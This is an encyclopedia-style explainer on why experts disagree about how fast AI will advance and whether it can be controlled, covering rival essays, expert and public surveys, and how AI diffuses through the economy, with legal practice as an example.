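# Expert disagreement about how fast AI will advance and whether it can be controlled

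## What do AI experts disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that people use intelligence to do, such as writing, programming, translating, planning and proving theorems. Most of the current argument is about large language models, which are programs that companies train on enormous amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions, solve problems and carry out tasks with little supervision. These systems have improved quickly since 2022, and experts disagree about what will happen next. Some expect the effects to be very large, like those of electricity, but to spread over decades and stay under human control. Others expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and to become hard to control soon afterwards. Still others think that companies and commentators exaggerate what the systems can do now or will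 soon be able to do.

In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. Views vary partly because people are answering different questions, including how fast AI's capabilities grow, how fast they change the economy, whether people can control very capable systems, and how bad a failure would be.

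### Four questions

Capability growth concerns what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it yet. Forecasters usually name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the landmark, meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and a date for AGI means little without one. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, writers from opposite sides of the debate agreed on a demanding definition, "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. A forecaster who takes AGI to mean a system that passes professional exams will give a much earlier date than one who means strong AGI, though the two may agree about how fast AI will advance.

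Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Most people imagine it arriving through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who helped write the joint essay, don't accept AGI or superintelligence as landmarks. They treat AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so no laboratory could produce it alone. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. Survey questions about when these landmarks will be reached therefore rest on an assumption they reject.

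Economic change is a separate matter, because a capability has no effect on output until people put it to work. Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for one, such as electricity, that firms use across the economy and that needs many complementary changes before it brings its full benefits. They call its spread through firms, institutions and daily life "diffusion", which can come very long after invention. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

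Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the goals and limits that its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down AI systems. A badly aligned system need not lead to loss of control if its operators watch it closely and give it little power. In a joint Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen that nobody has solved alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think other safeguards can provide much of the protection needed, but the other three expect those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

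Experts can also use the same word for events of very different severity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) gives two examples. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li included misinformation, disruption to work, bias and invasions of privacy among "catastrophic risks to society". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was talking about the destruction of humanity when he gave a 10% to 25% chance of disaster. People in the field informally call an estimate like Amodei's P(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

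P(doom) is a poor summary of what someone believes. Suppose, for simplicity, that catastrophe needs three things in turn, leaving aside disasters that people cause on purpose with AI:

P(doom) = P(very capable AI arrives) × P(loss of control, if it arrives) × P(catastrophe, if control is lost)

One person might put these three probabilities at 100%, 20% and 50%, and another at 20%, 50% and 100%. Multiplying them gives both people 10%, but they disagree about every term and should react differently to news. Proof that very capable AI was on its way would leave the first person's estimate at 10% and raise the second's to 50%. The formula does not include the speed of economic change.

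Three invented experts illustrate how people can agree on one question and disagree on another. An economist who studies how firms adopt software expects AI to outdo most professionals at most desk tasks by 2030. She expects employment and output to shift over thirty years, because hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise first, and she thinks ordinary security measures will keep accidents to the scale of a plane crash or a banking failure. A professor of machine learning thinks current methods will stall and expects AGI in the 2060s, but he has no idea how anyone would control such a system and thinks a failure could kill everybody. An engineer at an AI company expects superintelligence by 2030 and a transformed economy shortly after. She considers loss of control unlikely because alignment research is going well, but agrees with the professor that it could kill everybody.

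The economist and the engineer are both calm about whether AI can be controlled, but they would give a finance minister opposite advice because the economist expects economic change to be slow and the engineer expects it to be fast. The professor also expects slow change but is worried about control.

People's answers about speed and safety are not fully independent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set and not the other, but they also warn that combining parts of their outlook with parts of the rival one may be inconsistent. Rapid capability growth leaves less time to test safeguards, and a system that could do all the work of managers and engineers could presumably do some of the reorganising that slows diffusion. Still, an answer about speed does not settle the question of safety. In *Does it really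 matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on whether recursive self-improvement is near, and he has come to doubt that this is the right discussion to have.

### From Good's machine to two rival essays

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, described runaway machine improvement in 1965, before any system could plausibly attempt it. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument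 doesn't specify how long each round of improvement would take or how large the gains would be, and much of today's dispute about recursive self-improvement concerns these questions.

Good already recognized the control problem. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and a few pages later he raises the possibility that the human race will become redundant.

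He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did. On method he did much better: he expected a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement, which is a fair description of the language models of the 2020s. (He also suggested that tiny radio transmitters might connect the neurons.)

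The field then went through cycles of promise and disappointment, and researchers call the slumps "AI winters". In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had fallen well short of its promises, and Britain cut its support for the field. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to jobs such as diagnosing faults, but that market collapsed by the early 1990s. People continued to predict superhuman machines, with later dates. The novelist Vernor Vinge, as Smith recalls, placed the "Singularity", a runaway explosion of the kind Good described, between 2005 and 2030. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Good's date has passed, which is a reason to be wary of confident dates, but it is too early to count Vinge's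 and Bostrom's predictions as failures.

The public began paying attention after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Its signatories wanted the world to make it a priority to reduce the danger that AI wipes out humanity, as with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it, so it is good evidence that prominent people took the risk seriously, but not that they agreed about anything else.

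Two essays published in April 2025 shaped the current disagreement. *AI 2027*, published on April 3 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it trains AI systems to speed up its own research. During 2027, those systems go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, with median estimates somewhat later. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* followed on April 15. The timing was a coincidence, but readers have treated the two essays as a pair since.

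### Three positions

*AI 2027* takes the superintelligence view. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks this view into three claims: AI will probably automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the view's best-known proponent. Many staff of AI companies also hold it, as do many people in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, two overlapping movements with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put a 60% chance on recursive self-improvement by 2028, according to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Williams is sceptical of the view, but notes that its supporters outside the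 companies include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records.

Narayanan and Kapoor named the normal technology view and have stated it most fully. They hold that AI is a transformative general-purpose technology whose effects will take decades to spread, and that people can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their essay presents this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat AI. They class electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that AI's impacts would be gradual even if its capabilities kept advancing rapidly. Williams places Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker in a wider group of "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is improving fast but doubt the speed and scale of the changes the superintelligence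 view predicts. Narayanan (2026) limited the claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, where he described the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

The hype critique is the view that claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, are exaggerated. It has no founding essay, and its holders differ a good deal. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accepts that models have become much better at mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, but denies that this carries over to everything else that self-improvement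 would need. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticizes technology leaders' story that superintelligence is inevitable and only they can make it safe. An older version of the critique, which treats language models as elaborate autocomplete, has become much harder to defend since November 2026, when a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

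The labels "optimist" and "doomer" do not match these positions, and people who expect superintelligence include both. *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, a report on The Public's Radio, counts Nate Soares among the doomers. He thinks time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. Amodei also expects very powerful AI but fits both labels, since he thinks disaster is possible and told Axios' readers that things will otherwise go "really, really great". Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale but still expects harm from the companies' pursuit of it. Many people see Narayanan and Kapoor as the reassuring side, but they expect AI to bring the troubles of earlier technologies, such as inequality, along with social harms that nobody can foresee.

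People who share one of these two labels can also worry about different things. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, distinguishes those who fear far-future risks from those alarmed by the problems that chatbots and faked videos cause now. Both groups are pessimists, but they want different things done. Political party is also a poor guide to people's views on AI. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill.

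### Who counts as an expert?

The Center for AI Safety divides the signatories of its statement about extinction into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Amodei is listed as a scientist. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is listed among the other figures, as is Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who has spent much of his career studying how technology changes work. This division is defensible for that statement, but Brynjolfsson would be a better person to ask than most of the scientists about how fast AI will change the economy.

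Five groups have a reasonable claim to be heard. Machine-learning researchers understand how the systems work and where methods tend to fail, but their training does not cover labour markets or how governments behave in a crisis. Staff of AI companies see unreleased models and internal results, so they can judge capabilities better than outsiders, who cannot easily check those judgements. Salvaggio reports that when the evaluation organisation METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. AI company staff also have a large stake in the answer.

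Economists have studied how earlier technologies spread and can measure how AI is spreading now, but their data don't cover a machine that does research on itself. Forecasters, including "superforecasters" with a proven record of accurate predictions, are practised at turning vague expectations into probabilities, though usually about world events and seldom about AI. Social scientists know how institutions absorb or resist change, which is relevant to AI's effect on the economy and to whether safeguards that exist on paper work in practice.

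No field is the obvious authority on how severe an AI catastrophe would be. Nobody has observed one, and the relevant knowledge is spread among people who study pandemics, wars, power grids and weapons, few of whom work on AI.

An expert who predicts one aspect of AI well may predict another badly. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him sharply about the long-term future, call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". But they say its predictions about the effects on society were, on the whole, wrong even about the direction of change, and Kokotajlo has conceded this.

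## How far apart are experts when they are surveyed?

Well-known essays show which positions exist, but not how many experts hold each one. Several organisations have surveyed researchers, forecasters and AI company staff to find out. Reports of these surveys usually lead with the median answer, which is a poor summary of a divided group. If half of the experts say 2030 and the other half say 2090, a median somewhere in between matches no expert's answer. The spread of answers is more informative. The exact wording of the question also matters, because changing it can have very large effects on the answers.

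### AI researchers in 2023

The best-known figures come from the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. In October 2023, the group collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. It had asked nearly identical questions in 2016 and 2022, so the answers can be compared over time.

Some of the researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

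These forecasts are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Different people answered the two questions, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because the occupations question also produced much later dates in the earlier surveys. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and nursery teachers, while "every task" stays abstract. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the difference as a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently depending on how a question is put.

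Forecasts also changed quickly. The 2022 survey, fourteen months earlier, had given AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2060 and every occupation by 2164. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. AI Impacts also notes that individual researchers disagreed a lot with each other, which a single combined date doesn't show.

Many researchers were unsure whether advanced AI would be good or bad for humanity. Manifold's prediction market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) quotes the survey question, which told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely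 bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely, gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Because respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, these answers are not complete estimates of P(doom).

Wording affected these answers as well. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question. In 2022, two versions of the extinction question produced medians of 5% and 10%. *2022 AI expert survey results* suggests that the gap arose because different people answered each version and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few respondents can move the median from one to the other.

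Even the lower of these medians is high. In a separate study, 272 international experts assessed the risks of AI, and MIT Sloan reports that the catastrophic ones are far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk. Experts who put the chance of extinction at 2% and at 20% differ by a factor of ten, but both estimates are higher than any aviation regulator would accept.

### A panel that answers every month

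The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Phil Tetlock, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says there is little systematic work on the full range of views among experts and the public. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute sends them a new set of questions, or "wave", every month, and also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. It sometimes asks the same people a question again, so it can see who has changed their mind.

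Experts' forecasts differed widely in the early survey waves, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises two examples. The top quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The bottom quarter gave 30%. (The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so its proof in November 2026 has already settled the question.) The top quarter also expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and the bottom quarter expected 10%. The mathematics question is almost purely about capability, while the drugs question is partly about diffusion because it also depends on clinical trials, regulators and doctors.

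In wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to solve 33% of the hardest problems by the end of 2030. The top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. (A model reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.)

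Panellists who gave similar numbers often had opposite reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff. Panellists can therefore agree on a number while disagreeing about how AI works in the economy, and that disagreement will only show later, when it becomes clear whether there was a bubble.

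### Electricity, agriculture or the rise of humans

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, is the most useful so far because it repeated a question from the first wave. The question uses a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts, on average, gave a 35% chance that AI would be at Level 8 by 2040, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. That leaves 30% for Level 7 or lower.

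The average expert thinks AI is as likely to outrank electricity by 2040 as to match it, and nearly as likely to fall short. Level 8 fits the normal technology view of how large the change will be, but perhaps not of how slowly it will come, since 2040 was only fourteen years away.

The same wave included a question about AGI, defined as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did.

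The median expert gave 80% for the probability and 2050 for the year, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is easy to misread 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The date applies only if AGI comes before 2100, so the overall chance is lower:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Someone who gave the median answers would reach 50% in the late 2050s. The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 also measure how unsure a typical expert is, not how far apart experts are.

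Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047. The table compares the groups on other questions from wave 8. Its first row uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year in which AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
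| Average level expected on Silver's scale by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Expect AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

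Experts and superforecasters are close on most of these, and the gap between them on Silver's scale fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level in nine months. In wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute found that where the two groups differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. By wave 8, the superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks. Superforecasters have no special training in AI, so their agreement with the experts makes it harder to dismiss the experts' forecasts as enthusiasm for their own field.

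The average rose because many people changed their views a little, and few changed them completely. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The share of experts who considered Level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often picked Level 7, the same level as credit cards, in 2025 and Level 8 in 2026.

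Experts and superforecasters have differed more over whether AI research will suddenly speed up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which both groups estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% for experts in AI forecasting and 8% for superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on projects that take a month, so much of the doubt seems to be about whether AI will become that good at research.

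### Company leaders, their staff and everyone else

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI disagree with the LEAP experts much more than the superforecasters do. Wladawsky-Berger reports that industry leaders predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Their definitions are looser than the panel's, which accounts for some of the gap of more than twenty years, but probably not all of it.

Anthropic's employees expect AI to advance much further by 2030 than the American public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to both groups. A Korean summary of their report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the date as August 2026 and the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, the staff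 expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while employed Americans expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs.

The answers about people's own work are less comparable than they look, because the respondents do different jobs. Anthropic employs many programmers, and AI is very good at programming. A programmer and a nurse could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give very different answers about their own jobs. The Nobel question doesn't have this problem, because everyone was predicting the same event, and the gap on that question was 52 percentage points.

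The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. But Sacher and colleagues found a large difference in experience. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. When the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for the staff and 5.4% for the public. Beliefs about time saved explained more of that gap than anything else. The 17.1% figure is what the staff's other answers imply if the model is right. They did not have to predict it directly, and many might have found it implausible.

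In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. Their timeline is closer to the company leaders' than to LEAP's, but the sample is small and "AGI-like" is a much weaker standard than LEAP's definition. The CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, asked 350 experts who would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035. Of these, 46% expected only a few actors to be able to, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. Few chose anything in between, so an average would again have matched almost nobody's view.

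### Should development slow down?

Surveys about what people want show a different pattern from forecasts. In April 2025 Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which four in ten AI researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Just over half thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, but the question gave no date, so someone expecting AGI in 2030 and someone expecting it in 2300 could both agree.

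*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. The survey questions differ too much to treat this as a rise from 40%, since a researcher can reject "as quickly as possible" and still oppose any deliberate slowdown. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want an extra round of safety tests with people who want a ban. The result may not represent the whole field, depending on who answered, so it is better evidence that many researchers are uneasy than that most researchers want a slowdown.

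The public is uneasy too. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Together with the LEAP figures, these results show that the public expects less from AI than experts do and also likes the prospect less, which is odd if one assumes that people worry about AI because they believe in its power.

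### What weakens the figures

Most researchers invited to these surveys don't respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15% for its 2023 survey. The group argues that its methods are still better than those of *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to see whether the loudest voices in the debate represent the field. AI Impacts, which is judging a rival survey, says that only 4% of the people approached for it responded. Response rates also matter for interpreting AI Impacts' own results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the 2023 respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more. At a 15% response rate, that half is about one in thirteen of the researchers invited.

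This would distort the result if worried researchers were more likely to reply. In a discussion of the 2022 survey, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, someone who worked on the survey guessed that the effect was slight, because the invitations did not mention AGI or risk. After the 2016 survey, the team had also compared the demographics of people who answered with those of a random sample of people who didn't, and found little difference. That suggests the sample was not skewed by age or career stage, but people of the same age and rank can hold opposite views about AI. The result may also be biased in the other direction, since people who choose a career in AI research are probably more optimistic about its prospects than people who don't.

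A more basic objection, published in Scientific American, is that asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction exaggerates the risk. Critics also say that speculation about distant disasters distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A question can suggest a worry that respondents didn't already have, but they were free to answer zero, and surveys that left the subject out would not show how many researchers worry about it.

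Combining the answers also takes judgement. As Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains, each respondent in the AI Impacts surveys gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as "10% by 2035". An analyst fits a curve to each person's three pairs and then merges the curves. One simple way to merge them is to take the average:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

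The headline date is the year by which the average of the respondents' probabilities for a milestone reaches 50%. Suppose that three researchers give AGI by 2050 a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The average is 50%, the same as if all three had said 50%. A headline of "50% by 2050" can therefore come from a group that fully agrees or from one that is sharply divided.

LEAP's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. It gave 28% for a slow scenario. A reader objected that the institute had instead asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario when judging progress at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate, who therefore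 gives the rapid scenario no chance, would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of panellists to call it rapid. Someone who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will call it rapid would give the same answer. Readers therefore can't infer from the answers how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, although Wladawsky-Berger and others repeated the figure as a plain probability.

Forecast dates for AGI also tend to move back as time passes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a finding, from limited data, that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The 2023 survey's date for machines that can do every task was 24 years away, as was the date in LEAP's forecast for AGI, made in 2026. The definitions differ, and the 2022 survey's date was 38 years away, so the pattern does not always hold. It is still a reason to be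 careful with dates that fall within the forecaster's working life.

Survey results go out of date quickly because the field changes every few months. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. In the shorter gap between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, one of the combined forecast dates moved by 48 years.

### Where the gaps are widest

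Profession explains surprisingly little of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Experts and superforecasters on LEAP differ by three years, while a typical expert's own forecast spans 26 years. Anthropic's staff and the public also have similar views of what AI can do today.

The wide gaps are in forecasts for the next few years, including among the experts themselves. The top and bottom quarters of LEAP's experts were 51 percentage points apart on whether AI would help to solve a great mathematical problem, about as far apart as Anthropic's staff and the public were on a Nobel-level discovery. Company leaders expect human-level AI about two decades before the median expert expects AGI. The dates are less reliable than the ranking of the groups, because one change of wording moved the researchers' median by 69 years, but asking different groups the same question in the same month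 gives a fair idea of who expects more. On the risk of catastrophe, experts are less split into camps in the surveys than in the public argument, since many researchers who expect AI to turn out well also put the chance of disaster at 5% or more.

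## Why might AI change the world only gradually?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades to spread. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a new capability affects the economy only after people have built products with it, learned to use them and reorganised their work, and that better AI does little to speed up most of these steps. Most survey questions about the future of AI ask what it will be able to do by a certain year, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the answers reveal little about how soon ordinary life will change.

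### Four stages and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their account from diffusion-of-innovations theory, which studies how new ideas and tools spread through a society. In their terms, invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, laws and habits change to suit it.

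In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave each stage an example, a way to measure it and some reasons why it takes time:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps professionals | Products are unreliable, and the last details take long to get right |
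| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use | People have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

People often use evidence about one stage to make a claim about another. A record benchmark score is evidence about invention, and a large number of users is evidence about adoption, but neither shows that hospitals or factories have changed how they work.

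Narayanan and Kapoor are most willing to grant rapid progress at the stage of invention. They see some obstacles even there, although their main argument doesn't depend on them. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and for most of the past ten years they have built on a single design, the transformer. They also point to an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time catching on in fields that publish more papers.

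Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences and a computer cannot simulate the task well. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let companies drive in more realistic conditions, and the data from those drives improved the software. That loop took more than two decades because cars cannot safely learn by crashing over and over. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it on the job in each industry or even each firm, and privacy concerns make it hard to pool what the systems learn. Where the knowledge doesn't exist yet, gaining it requires experiments on people, as in drug trials or economic policy, and societies restrict how fast those experiments can go.

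The adoption of AI depends on people's habits. OpenAI released models that work through problems at length before answering and are much better at hard ones. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their September 2025 guide. They also warn against reading too much into surveys that find most doctors using AI, because many of those doctors use it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage doctors from going much further.

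The main historical evidence about diffusion comes from the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a central engine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little, so many had little reason to hurry. The large gains came after manufacturers redesigned the whole factory around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose account Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, this took nearly forty years from the opening of Thomas Edison's first central power station in 1882, even though good motors were on sale for much of that time.

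The stages also affect each other. Developers find out what is wrong with a product by watching people use it, so slow adoption delays the next version. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that a burst of invention would automatically speed up the later stages.

### AI in legal practice

In legal work, for example, the invention stage was the development of the language model. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers, which led to predictions that AI would soon replace lawyers.

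The next stage is a product that a law firm can use. Language models sometimes invent court cases, so the product has to check its citations. It also has to work with the firm's own files without exposing clients' secrets. Tasks such as summarising, translating and searching documents are fairly easy to turn into products, because developers can tell whether the output is right. Drafting a legal argument is harder, because good lawyers disagree about strategy and developers have no agreed answers to test the product against.

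Individual lawyers have to decide which tasks to trust AI with. A lawyer who files a case that the AI invented must answer to the judge for it, so she checks the output, which uses up some of the time she saved. It makes sense to start with low-risk tasks, but lawyers need experience to learn which tasks those are.

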